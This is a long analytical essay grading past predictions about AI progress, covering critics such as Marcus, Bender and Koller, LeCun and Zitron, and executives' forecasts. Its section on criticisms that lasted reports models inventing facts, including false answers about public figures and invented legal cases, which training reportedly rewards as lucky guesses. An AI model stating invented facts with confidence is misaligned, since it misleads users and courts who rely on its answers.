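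This reply shifts the argument from what models will do to what their success means. That is a legitimate subject, but the lists of wrong answers are then weaker evidence than they seemed in 2020. If wrong answers are evidence that a model lacks a world model, right answers should be at least some evidence that it has one.

### Whether the answers leaked

A sceptic can reply that models pass old tests because the tests are now in their training data. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?*, a March 2022 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, raised an early suspicion of this kind after published questions were put to GPT-3 again. When first asked about a spurious correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets, GPT-3 had given different nonsense each time. Now it gave the same sensible reply on every attempt, saying that there was no known reason for the correlation, and this reply looks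 like something an employee might have typed in.

A more ordinary explanation is that by 2022 OpenAI was training GPT-3 on people's ratings of its answers, which tends to make a model's replies more sensible and more alike. Davis and Marcus noticed the similarity too. The new answer they got about the lawyer in the bathing suit matched Alexander's almost word for word for the first 15 words.

The two explanations overlap somewhat, because OpenAI took many of its training prompts from what users typed into its public test page, and a critic's own question could have been among them. But the June 2022 rerun is good evidence against large-scale patching. The 2020 prompts had been on a public website for almost two years, with comments on what was wrong with each answer, and the model still passed only half of them.

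Changing the questions is a better way to check whether models have memorised the answers. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a data company, wrote more than a thousand new arithmetic word problems to match a widely used public set. Several models scored noticeably lower on the new problems, probably because they had memorised some of the old ones, but the leading models' scores barely dropped.

Models did worse when researchers at Apple added an irrelevant sentence to such problems the same year, for instance that some of the fruit someone picked was smaller than average. The score of o1-preview fell from about 95% to 77%, and the scores of weaker models fell far more.

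Leaks therefore explain some passes by weaker models but very few by the best ones. The Apple result supports a narrower criticism that Marcus and Davis had made earlier, that a model can have an ability and lose it when the wording changes.

### The octopus and the sum

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more principled argument that a system trained only on the form of language, meaning its marks or sounds, can't learn its meaning. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I. Each pair in M joins an expression e to a communicative intent i, which is something outside language that the speaker wants to get across. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e, but a system trained only on form is given many examples of e and none of i.

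"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, and illustrates this with a story. Two people on separate islands talk by telegraph, and a very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen either island, but it learns to predict the replies. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it fails because it doesn't know what a stick is.

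"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) includes GPT-2's responses, from December 2019, to a plea for help from someone being attacked by a bear. GPT-2 suggested punching the bear with a stick and running to the store, and in another attempt it produced only the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt". Today's chatbots give the usual advice about backing away slowly and looking large.

Whether that counts against Bender and Koller depends on the purpose of their octopus story. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a commentary on the debate, calls their scenarios "illustrative, not diagnostic". On that reading, the story illustrates what the training data lacks, and no answer a model gives about bears could refute it.

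Bender and Koller discuss systems that learn to translate without ever seeing paired sentences. They admit that if such systems matched ordinary translation software, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they say the surprising consequence would then be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This partly invites readers to treat their claim as a definition more than a forecast, because it can be reconciled with any result in the same way.

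In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller wrote that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. In an appendix they gave a very easy one, completing the phrase "Three plus five equals". GPT-2 had answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number at all. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM" (language model).

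Bender and Koller's prediction about arithmetic was already false when they presented it at a conference in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had reported that GPT-3, given some worked examples in its prompt, got every two-digit addition right, about 80% of three-digit ones, and only about a quarter of four-digit ones. GPT-3 fits Bender and Koller's definition of a language model exactly, since OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. OpenAI also searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found fewer than 1% of them, so memorization doesn't explain the result.

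The model evidently learned something about numbers from written sums alone. If it still doesn't know what "three" means, then doing arithmetic doesn't require knowing what numbers mean, and the appendix was wrong to use the sum as a test.

Some of Bender and Koller's other examples can't be tested on real models. In one, a system reads all the Java programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and then has to work out what a program will print. Models now do this quite well, but Bender and Koller grant that GitHub's code includes tests that pair inputs with expected outputs. Most current models also train on images and on feedback about their answers, and the argument explicitly exempts systems with such extra information. GPT-3 remains the cleanest test of the claim, and it failed on the bear question more often than on the addition problem.

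### LeCun's table and Hofstadter's bridge

In a January 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted that a model trained on text would not learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. Everyone knows this, but LeCun believed that no text explains it, so not even "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is" would learn it.

LeCun ruled out models of any size, so one text-trained model that handles the case is enough to prove him wrong. ChatGPT could do it in its first months. Its training text came almost entirely from before the podcast interview, so it can't have learned the answer from LeCun. Anyone who repeats the test now has to change the objects, because transcripts of the interview include the explanation he thought no text contained.

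His reasoning probably failed because he looked only for a sentence that states the rule. A model can also learn the rule from thousands of stories in which someone bumps a table and the glasses on it spill.

LeCun argued more broadly that text contains only a tiny part of what a mind needs to know about the world, and that machines should learn mostly from video. A model's correct answer to a question about a table doesn't refute that. The surveys of researchers showed that robots have lagged behind language models, which fits his view fairly well.

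In 2019, LeCun dismissed Marcus's trophy example as a quirk of numbers, but he later changed sides. About three years later, Marcus complained in *Gaslighting and reality in AI* that LeCun was now making Marcus's own criticisms without citing him.

In June 2022, Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, published in The Economist some nonsense questions that he and a colleague, David Bender, had put to GPT-3. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported for the second time across Egypt, and GPT-3 answered October 2016. Hofstadter concluded that the model did not realize how little it understood, though he later changed his mind about language models.

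Hofstadter correctly reported that GPT-3 played along with nonsense questions when the prompt gave it no help. His criticism was somewhat unfair, because users had already found in 2020 that GPT-3 would object to nonsense if the prompt included a few examples of doing so. When asked his question about the Golden Gate Bridge being moved across Egypt, current chatbots generally point out that this never happened.

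A year later Hofstadter said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that the progress of AI frightened him. He was revising a much older expectation that machines would take far longer to reach this point. His 2022 article described one model, and he had not lost a wager or missed a stated forecast.

### The confident essays

Optimists' predictions from those years should be scored the same way, but many are too vague. Sutskever told The New Yorker in 2019 that GPT-2, given the computing power and the data, would "do amazing things". Most people would now agree, but no outcome could have clearly shown him to be wrong.

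Gwern Branwen, who later agreed to referee Alexander's image bet, made a fuller case in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that language models would gain further abilities as they grew. Models are trained to reduce their loss, a measure of how badly they predict the next piece of text. Branwen argued that the early gains come from learning spelling and grammar. The remaining errors are in places where a good guess depends on knowing facts, keeping track of who did what earlier in a story, or following an argument, so a model has to get better at these things to reduce its loss further. Branwen saw no sign that the gains from larger models were tailing off.

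He was right about the direction when few well-informed people agreed with him. But he didn't name a benchmark or a year, so he can't get credit for the timing.

The blogger nostalgebraist set out the same argument and disagreed with it in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* (2021). Nostalgebraist accepted that the loss would keep falling, but argued that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning but remain weaker at this than at their other abilities, and "little will come of it".

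That was a proper prediction, and it was badly wrong. Minerva scored far higher on MATH than earlier models the following year, and mathematics has since become one of AI's strongest areas. Nostalgebraist might answer that the largest gains came with reasoning models such as o1, which are more than larger versions of GPT-3. That is a reasonable point, but it doesn't explain the earlier gains from Minerva and GPT-4.

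In December 2020, Lukas Finnveden plotted the benchmark scores of GPT-3 and its smaller versions against their loss and extended the lines. He estimated that getting close to the best possible performance would take at least a thousandfold increase in training computation, and wrote that he would be somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase were enough.

Outsiders estimate that GPT-4 took around 70 times as much computation to train as GPT-3. GPT-4's scores on three of the benchmarks that OpenAI had reported for GPT-3 were as follows.

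| Benchmark | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (harder school science questions) | 51% | 96% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79% | 95% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 78% | 88% |

Two of the three scores were close to the maximum well before Finnveden had predicted from a graph of scaling trends. Part of the reason is that OpenAI not only made GPT-4 larger than GPT-3 but also used more data for its size and trained it on human feedback. Finnveden had allowed for better methods, but only by about a factor of ten.

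The doubters look worse than the optimists in this record, partly because their claims were easier to test. Marcus, Davis, Bender and Koller published their exact prompts, so anyone could try them on the next model. Few optimists published anything that could be so clearly proved wrong.

### The criticisms that lasted

Language models can now handle nearly every specific example of failure in these essays. The more general complaints have held up better, especially that users can't trust what a model says. Summers-Stay compared GPT-3 to an improvising actor who never breaks character and "will just fake it" when he doesn't know something.

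That still fairly describes one common failure. In OpenAI's tests in April 2025, its o3 model gave false answers to 33% of questions about public figures, about twice the rate of the older o1. That September, researchers at the company argued that models invent facts because training and benchmarks reward lucky guesses but not admitting ignorance. Courts were still finding invented cases in legal filings, hundreds of them by the end of 2025.

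Reliability is also still uneven. On METR's measure, the tasks that models complete 80% of the time are much shorter than those they complete half the time. A user who hands over a long task often gets a good result but often can't tell beforehand whether they will, which is close to what Marcus and Davis wrote about the grape juice.

Both men still reject the idea that common sense emerges from vast quantities of data. Mind Matters' *Common sense is still out of reach for chatbots* reports an article in which they look back at the 2020 experiments and repeat this view. It is hard to accept as a claim about how models behave, given how many of the two men's commonsense questions models now answer.

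Their complaint about trust has held up better, but it was also safer. They never said how low the error rate had to be for them to call a model trustworthy, so no model could have proved them wrong.

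## Checks of everything a prominent sceptic has claimed

The best-known lines from the essays of 2019 to 2022 are a poor guide to how often a sceptic is right, because people quote a confident claim mostly when it has failed. Two reviews from 2026 each graded a sceptic's collected output instead. Dave Goldblatt's analysis found Gary Marcus more right than wrong, whereas Dan Luu found Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer and podcaster, wrong about nearly everything. Some of that difference probably arose because Goldblatt's graders kept almost every statement, while Luu excluded statements that were too vague or too safe to fail.

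### 2,218 claims from Marcus's newsletter

Dave Goldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* covers 474 posts that Marcus published between May 2022 and early 2026. AI systems extracted 2,218 claims from the posts and graded them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. The results are in the public GitHub repository marcus-claims-dataset.

Anthropic's Claude gave each claim a verdict based on its own judgement. As a more cautious cross-check, OpenAI's ChatGPT sorted the claims into 164 themes and compared them with AI companies' documents. The two systems' results matched on the clearest groups of claims, such as those about security holes, and differed on borderline ones.

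Goldblatt concluded that Marcus was more right than wrong on the claims that could be checked, and that he did best when he pointed to a specific technical fault. In a Hacker News discussion that the site frontpage reproduces, Goldblatt said the graders had marked 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations, the facts that chatbots invent, as supported, and 41% of 63 claims about a financial bubble as contradicted. The evidence most strongly contradicted his claim that deep learning, the method behind all language models, was hitting a wall. Marcus made that claim more and more often as the contrary evidence grew.

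Most claims about hallucinations describe a flaw that was already visible. They were true in 2022 and still true in 2026, so each repetition adds another success to the total. Claims about a bubble are mostly forecasts. Goldblatt's figures don't score description and prediction separately, but comparing these two groups comes closest, and it suggests that Marcus described AI's faults better than he predicted its future. The comparison is rough because some claims about hallucinations are forecasts that the problem will last, and a bubble claim that the graders didn't mark as contradicted may still be unresolved.

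Several people in the discussion thought the overall result meant little. One listed "supported" claims that hardly anyone would dispute, including "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand". Another suggested grading linked claims together, so that a true statement would earn less credit when Marcus used it to argue for a false one. That would be a fairer test of his newsletter, because readers take away the conclusion. Under Goldblatt's method, a post that lists five real mistakes by chatbots and wrongly concludes that the technology has stopped improving would score five out of six.

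Collections that contain only forecasts tend to look worse. HN Predictions' *The Ledger* (2026) gathers forecasts that Hacker News users have made since 2008 on subjects from cryptocurrency to start-ups. Of the 5,807 that had come due and been graded, 41% came true cleanly. Marcus's result isn't comparable with that figure until someone removes the descriptions from his claims. This is possible in principle because the dataset of his claims records each one's type and time horizon.

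### AI systems as graders

No human checked the verdicts. Claude marked as supported Marcus's claim that Tesla's product names mislead drivers about what the cars can do and may cause deaths, and a commenter asked what evidence the verdict was based on. Goldblatt replied that relevant evidence exists, including investigations by the American road-safety regulator, but that the dataset shows none of it and the verdict currently rests only on Claude's word.

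AI models often disagree about this kind of judgement. Lenz, a claim-checking platform, asked five leading models to rate each of 1,000 claims as true, mostly true, misleading or false. All five agreed on 328 claims, four agreed on 224, and three agreed on 316. No verdict had a majority on the other 132.

Those counts are enough to show that the models made many errors. Only one verdict on each claim can be right, so even if the most popular one always was, the dissenters were wrong. When no verdict has a majority, at least three of the five models must be wrong. The share of wrong verdicts is therefore at least

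(224 × 1 + 316 × 2 + 132 × 3) / 5,000 = 25%.

Many of these errors may be small, such as "mostly true" in place of "true". Random errors also do limited harm to a comparison between large groups of claims, because they are more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one. A bias shared by Claude and ChatGPT is more worrying. They learned from much of the same text, and both graded claims about systems like themselves, a circularity that Goldblatt acknowledged. Goldblatt seems right to describe the dataset as closer to "a structured first draft" than a final verdict.

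The choice of categories can also make the person being graded look more accurate, whoever does the grading. In *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI*, an AI system grades the past statements of its owner, the security writer Daniel Miessler. The first version had ten categories, and readers noticed that seven of them were ways of being right. The current version has five categories.

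### Marcus's seven predictions for 2024

On 10 March 2024 Marcus posted seven short predictions for the rest of the year. In *Review of past predictions*, written at the start of 2025, he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for OpenAI's o3. He later asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, for a critique.

Habryka wrote out the opposite of each prediction, asked which version fitted 2024 better, and then gave the prediction a score from 0 to 1. Writing out the opposite is useful for short predictions because it shows what would have counted as a miss.

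| Prediction | Habryka's inversion | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 models at GPT-4's level | Fewer than 7, or more than 10 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | A massive advance | 0 |
| Price wars | Companies rarely need to cut prices to compete | 1 |
| Very little moat for anyone | Leading companies can earn a lot without much worry about rivals | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | (none written out) | 1 |
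| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Adoption near zero, or among the fastest in US history | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | Very low or very high returns, with very few or very many companies sharing most of the profit | 0.1 |
| **Total** | | **3.25 of 7** |

For the first prediction, Habryka used Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least as much computing power as GPT-4. He counted more than 20 from 2024, made by over ten companies. Marcus replied that only about two such models existed when he made the prediction, and that people were surprised to hear they would become common. The prediction was wrong because Marcus had set an upper limit, and another commenter pointed out that he could have had full credit by saying "7 or more".

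The dispute about GPT-5 is harder to settle. Habryka argued that the prediction was plainly false because reasoning models such as o1 and o3 were the largest advance in years. Marcus answered that he had explicitly named GPT-5 as a yardstick, that nearly everyone had thought it was imminent, and that it had not appeared. A commenter found that prediction markets in January 2024 put the chance of GPT-5 coming out before 2025 at 76%. If Marcus had put that chance at 20%, his Brier score would have been 0.04, against 0.58 for the market.

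He deserves credit for predicting that GPT-5 wouldn't come out, but his main claim was "No massive advance", and he allowed for a GPT-5 that disappointed people. One commenter noted that if OpenAI had called one of its reasoning models GPT-5, the prediction could have changed from true to false with no difference in the technology, and thought half credit would be reasonable. That seems fair, particularly since the o3 that OpenAI released in 2025 was reportedly not the same model it had shown in December.

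Habryka's case on corporate adoption is weaker than his score of 0 suggests. His inversion of the prediction leaves out adoption that is fast but not historically fast, so it isn't a true opposite. He pointed out that almost every company was trying to put AI into its products. Marcus replied that trials are not adoption, and cited surveys of companies that had not got the return they expected. The word "lasting" also made the prediction nearly impossible to grade after nine months.

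Habryka counted Nvidia, whose earnings from AI chips were enormous, when he judged the forecast about profits. Marcus later insisted that he meant the companies that make models, and he very probably did, since his phrase "split 7–10 ways" matches his forecast of 7–10 models. But his review reported that most of those companies had lost money, so a strict grader could mark him wrong because there was little profit to split. He was still right to doubt that model makers would soon earn large profits.

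If the predictions about the advance, adoption and profits get half credit and Habryka's other scores stay the same, the total is about 4.7. Habryka said that 4 would not be crazy and that 5 would be a serious stretch, and no reasonable reading gives 7.

Marcus called the critique "incredibly uncharitable". A third participant suggested that the two men had judged the predictions against the expectations of different groups. People in Habryka's circle had assumed since mid-2023 that dozens of models would soon match GPT-4, so a forecast of 7–10 looked cautious to them, but it looked bold to the people Marcus talked to.

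Marcus also made claims that year beyond the seven predictions. In the same review he admitted to being "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round, but it raised money at a valuation above $150 billion. He also conceded that he had exaggerated in calling 2024 the year of AI disillusionment, and that AI-generated misinformation had so far done less harm than he had feared.

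### His predictions for 2025 and 2026

Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025 and sorted them by confidence into high (17), medium (six) and low (two). A year later, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. If "high confidence" means about 95%, a well-calibrated forecaster would expect about 16 of them to be correct (0.95 × 17).

But nine of the 17 predictions were that something would continue, including copyright lawsuits, hallucinations and weak American regulation. Others were that AGI would not arrive, that AI would replace few if any radiologists, and that it would replace less than 10% of the workforce. The list is close to a forecast that nothing would change, and few forecasters would have disagreed with these predictions, so getting them right is weak evidence of skill.

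Marcus made a riskier prediction about AI agents, which he expected to be "endlessly hyped" in 2025 but far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow uses. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, largely agrees. He describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Newport interviewed Marcus for the article, so the two judgements aren't fully independent. The main exception was programming, where Newport considers Claude Code and Codex successes that no other kind of work could match. The accuracy of the prediction therefore depends partly on whether programming is a "very narrow" use, which it clearly wasn't for the companies selling these tools.

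Marcus's predictions of change were less accurate. He predicted with medium confidence that the valuations of major AI companies could start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's rose to $500 billion by October. He also expected neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with systems that follow explicit rules, to become much more prominent. A critic in the discussion of Goldblatt's dataset argued that coding agents already fit that description, since they pair a language model with ordinary software that runs and checks its work. On that reading the prediction came true, but through systems built on the language models that Marcus considered a dead end.

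Metaculus tried to make some of the list scorable with the 12 questions in *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts*. Several keep Marcus's wording, such as whether profits will "continue to be modest" and whether adoption will be "tentative", so two people who agreed on every figure could still answer them differently.

His predictions for 2026 are fewer and mostly less specific. He expected no AGI in 2026 or 2027, and by most definitions it has not arrived. AI has solved famous mathematical problems this year, so the prediction looks less safe than when he made it. Marcus (2026) defended it in September in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, pointing out that machines still make things up and can't write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. He also predicted that domestic robots would be "all demo and very little product", but didn't say how many sales would prove him wrong.

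Marcus's boldest forecast was that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble and the moment Wall Street began to lose confidence in generative AI. In early November 2026 the markets lost $2.5 trillion in a day, and *Marcus on AI* (2026) ran a headline saying that the bubble "may finally have popped". Two weeks later Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering, a record according to HN Predictions. Investors would probably not have bought that much if they had lost confidence in 2025. However, Marcus had allowed for valuations to rise before they fell, and a prediction about how people will see 2025 in hindsight has no obvious end date.

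Marcus also thought that a public backlash might eventually lead US President Donald Trump to distance himself from AI. In November Reuters quoted Trump as saying he did not mind "guardrails", but Bloomberg reported later that month that he still opposed robust regulation. Marcus's last prediction, which looks correct so far, was that his forecasts for 2026 would be less accurate than those for 2025, because the field had become more open to new ideas.

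### Luu's review of Ed Zitron

Ed Zitron runs a public relations firm and has a newsletter with more than 80,000 subscribers, according to a Wired profile quoted in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026). He argues that AI has little use and that the companies selling it can't make money. In *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, the journalist Nick Heer described the findings of Luu's review as "one wrong prediction after another".

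When reviewing futurists in 2022, Luu read whole books and stopped when an author became repetitive. Luu thought that rule would end a review of Zitron after a few predictions, so Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions, with no preference for hits or misses, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. Luu dropped some items that ChatGPT had misread, most of which would have counted against Zitron.

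The table gives examples of both capability and business predictions.

| Kind | What Zitron said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hallucinations had improved as much as they would, which capped AI at its 2024 level | Models kept improving |
| Capability | He saw "no signs" in 2024 that the design behind language models could do significantly more | Reasoning models came out that September |
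| Business | Google's forecast of 500 million Gemini users by the end of 2025 was absurd | 750 million |
| Business | Cursor, a coding-tool company, had no realistic buyer | It sold for $60 billion |
| Business | In November 2024, Meta, Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow | Revenue rose 22%, 15% and 17% in 2025 |
| Business | OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money | It raised the money; Luu leaves this out |

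The second quotation comes from simianwords, a Hacker News user who collects Zitron's predictions to discredit them. The others are in Luu's review.

Luu cares more about the capability predictions, because the models will go on changing how people work even if particular companies fail. If OpenAI and Anthropic went bankrupt, other people would get rich from the same technology. This is a reasonable priority for someone interested in what AI can do, but Zitron's case centres on the economics, and a crash would vindicate part of it.

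#### Predictions that can't fail

The last row of the table shows how Luu handles a prediction that can hardly be wrong. A Reddit user had listed it among Zitron's failures because OpenAI had not collapsed. Luu checked the original post and found that Zitron had named two possible outcomes, one of which happened. Luu still gave Zitron no credit, because OpenAI's own projections showed it losing money, and a company losing money must either find more money or close.

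Including predictions that can't fail would make almost any record look good. If a commentator makes ten bold predictions with near certainty and all ten fail, their Brier score is about 1. Adding 90 predictions that can't fail improves the score to about 0.1 and raises the share of correct predictions from zero to 90%. Luu's rule avoids this problem. Goldblatt's dataset has no equivalent rule, which is one reason to discount its finding that Marcus was more right than wrong.

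Luu's rule has the opposite weakness. A grader who removes the safest predictions also removes many correct ones, and has to decide case by case what was too safe. Luu was also somewhat inconsistent. Zitron predicted that Meta would die but gave no date, and Luu admits that someone could say it just hasn't died yet. That makes the prediction unfalsifiable by the standard Luu applied elsewhere. Luu graded it as a claim about the present, which is defensible because Zitron also said the companies had turned to AI in desperation. Their profits were growing quickly at the time.

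Luu also left out false statements about the past, which would have made Zitron's record worse. In December 2024 Zitron said that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 he said that models were basically the same as a year before.

#### Whether the review is fair

ChatGPT's list of predictions is the easiest part of the method to challenge, because nobody knows how they were selected. The list may well have favoured predictions that critics had already quoted online. Luu believed that the review still contained errors and suggested that a team of independent graders would do better. After publication, a reader found an error: a prediction Luu had taken to be about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5.

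The review is also openly hostile. Luu calls much of Zitron's work nonsense, suspects him of acting angry for an audience, and compares him with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who spent decades predicting mass famine. This hostility doesn't affect the revenue figures, but it may have affected how Luu read ambiguous sentences, and Luu admits to becoming careless after reading a lot of bad arguments. But Luu has no obvious stake in AI's success beyond index funds and some small investments, and has criticised both inflated forecasts and METR's time horizons.

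Luu's estimate of Zitron's confidence is less reliable. Zitron wrote that someone at Google should have been fired over the Gemini forecast, and Luu reads some of his remarks as probabilities of 99.9999% or more. Zitron routinely insults people, so his insults are weak evidence of how sure he was. But even if he was only 90% sure, each miss gives a Brier score of 0.81.

Luu's criticism of Zitron's reasoning doesn't depend on any of this. Zitron cited an outside estimate of falling Facebook use as evidence that Meta was dying, although Meta's own figures showed use of its products rising. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found that a spreadsheet behind Zitron's estimate of Anthropic's 2025 revenue counted ten days in March twice and skipped ten in February. Zitron had suggested that the low total, $3.6 billion, pointed to something suspicious at Anthropic. Correcting the dates removed the discrepancy.

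Zitron's defenders say either that he never made the predictions or that he is early rather than wrong. The second defence could work for a predicted market crash, but not for the claim that models would stop improving in 2024, because they have improved since then. In a Reddit comment that Luu quotes, Zitron attributed the hostility towards him to his emotional honesty and the thoroughness of his work, which he said frustrates less thorough people.

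He has been more direct about the failed dates. In one newsletter he wrote that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time". He stood by his prediction, but proposed to define what a collapse would look like instead of dating it. Luu found that he made fewer dated predictions after that.

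## Near-term forecasts by company leaders and enthusiasts

People who expect fast progress have kept making predictions with specific dates, often only a year or two ahead, in interviews and on X. Jessica Taylor, a researcher who writes on LessWrong, collects these predictions and checks them once those dates have passed.

### Taylor's yearly collections

Taylor collects dated predictions about AI and sets an email reminder for each date. *2023 in AI predictions*, the first of the yearly lists, arranges forecasts by due date, and later lists add verdicts on the older entries. Taylor adds predictions as they turn up, without trying to be systematic, and prefers specific claims about the near future because readers can check them soon. Most verdicts are a word or a sentence long, and some come from the people who made the predictions.

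Two forecasts from the first list were due by 2024, and both forecasters conceded that they had been wrong. One had expected several long-awaited breakthroughs to arrive at once within a year. The other had given an 80% chance that most people would soon consider the problem of keeping advanced AI under control largely solved or on the way to being solved.

The 2025 list has twelve verdicts on predictions about that year: one correct, one partly correct and ten false. Nine of the ten false predictions were overestimates. The correct prediction came from Gary Marcus, who said that no system would manage more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage.

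The forecasts marked "false" missed by very different amounts. The X user teortaxesTex expected an open model as good as OpenAI's o3 to fit on fairly modest hardware by the third quarter of 2025, and DeepSeek released a model of about that standard one quarter late. Another user expected a score of 75% by the end of the year on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, but the best score was 37.2%. A third predicted that Manus, an AI agent, would improve and replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months.

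Taylor concluded that the predictions mostly overestimated progress, and warned of a selection effect. Striking predictions about the near future tend to come from people who expect AI to be impressive soon, since people who expect an ordinary year rarely post about it.

The way the forecasts were selected adds a further bias. A reader of the first list complained that it left out people with long timelines, some of whom had put the chance of AGI by 2027 below 1%. Taylor replied that long timelines seemed like the default view, so the short ones stood out, and added two sceptics. But one of their forecasts runs to 2043 and the other is for "centuries", so neither can be confirmed soon enough to offset the failed 2025 forecasts.

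Taylor, by contrast, made the only false prediction in the tally of twelve that underestimated language models. It concerned a word puzzle that reasoning models later solved. Taylor also wrote eight puzzles about arranging coloured stones in a grid, kept most of them offline, and predicted that the best language model would probably not solve half of them by the end of 2024. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed, and gave a 70% chance that a model could solve a similar grid puzzle by then. OpenAI's o1 solved seven of Taylor's eight. This exchange isn't counted in the tally because it took place in the comments.

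The tally is therefore good evidence about bold short-range claims that people repeat on X, but poor evidence about forecasters in general. For comparison, *Grading my 2024 AI predictions* includes every prediction about that year from a private list written in January 2024. One correct prediction was that a music-generating app would have a million users. Another, which few people would have quoted at the time, was that AI assistants would still be unable to use a web browser unsupervised for more than 30 seconds.

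### Whether the dates recede

People often complain that the dates AI executives predict stay equally far in the future as time passes. The table can be used to check this for three executives, and most of the statements in it come from Taylor's lists.

| Who | Said in | Forecast | Due | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 2023 | AI could write a novel as good as J. K. Rowling's, discover new physics or invent new technology | November 2026 | no such novel; the rest is too vague to settle |
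| Musk | 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human | end of 2025 | mostly false, in Taylor's judgement |
| Musk | 2025 | AI smarter than any human at anything | end of 2026 | not met |
| Altman | by 2024 | AGI in five years "give or take" | about 2029 | open |
| Altman | 2025 | AGI "probably" within the president's term | January 2029 | open |
| Amodei | 2023 | An hour's talk with a model could be like one with a well-educated person | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | roughly right |
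| Anthropic | 2025 | "Powerful AI" | late 2026 or early 2027 | open, not met so far |
| Amodei | 2025 | Much the same thing, at 70–80% confidence | 2027 to 2029 | open |

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, only partly fits the complaint. His predicted date for superintelligence moved almost a year closer between 2023 and 2024, then a year back in 2025. He was no less confident after the delay, saying in 2025 that superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". With less than a month of 2026 left, AI has solved famous mathematical problems but still writes weak fiction and struggles with unfamiliar video games, so it is plainly not "smarter than any human at anything".

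Musk's 2023 forecast is harder to grade because it joins three items with "or". If any one of them is enough, a lenient grader could count some AI-designed algorithm as new technology and mark the forecast correct. Musk seems to have meant all three as examples of one very high standard, and by that standard he was wrong.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has hardly changed his date for AGI, which he has put at five years from 2024 and at the end of the presidential term in January 2029. His forecast is vague, although he once said that AGI would handle 95% of what marketers pay agencies and creative professionals to do, which a grader could at least begin to check.

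Altman's forecast about agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, failed sooner. In January 2025 he wrote that the first of them might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Newport's review found that this happened in programming and hardly anywhere else, though Altman had said only that it "may" happen.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2023 that within two or three years a model might pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. He was about right. Nobody set a formal test, but current chatbots can hold such a conversation on almost any subject, although they sometimes invent facts.

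Amodei and Anthropic have been less consistent about stronger systems, which the company predicted sooner and with fewer stated doubts than he did. In early 2025 Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can use any interface a person uses for digital work, work through tasks for hours, days or weeks, and interface with the physical world. In March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei described much the same thing but put it two, three or "maybe" four years away. He said he was perhaps 70% or 80% confident, and that progress might stop within months.

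Public models now complete about half of the software tasks that take an expert 27 hours, so the part of the forecast about long tasks has held up well, but the part about Nobel Prize winners has not, at least outside mathematics. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains far behind them at choosing which goals to pursue. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that future models, not its current ones, might soon bring "dramatically accelerated" progress. Early 2027 therefore looks too soon, though it would be rash to rule it out after the surprises of 2026.

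### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei made his best-known forecast in the same March 2025 talk. He thought that in three to six months the world would reach the point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months AI might be writing essentially all of it. He expected that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure.

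The deadline was September 2025. Whether he was right, and when, depends on which code he meant.

#### All code

Amodei was answering a question about jobs and didn't limit his forecast to one company, so the most natural reading is that he meant code in general, and on that reading he was far off. The Information checked the forecast after six months by asking Claude, which graded it F. From industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production (the software people use). A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but even a large error would leave the true share well below 90%. The head of one AI start-up told The Information that 90% might be plausible for front-end code, the visible part of a website or app.

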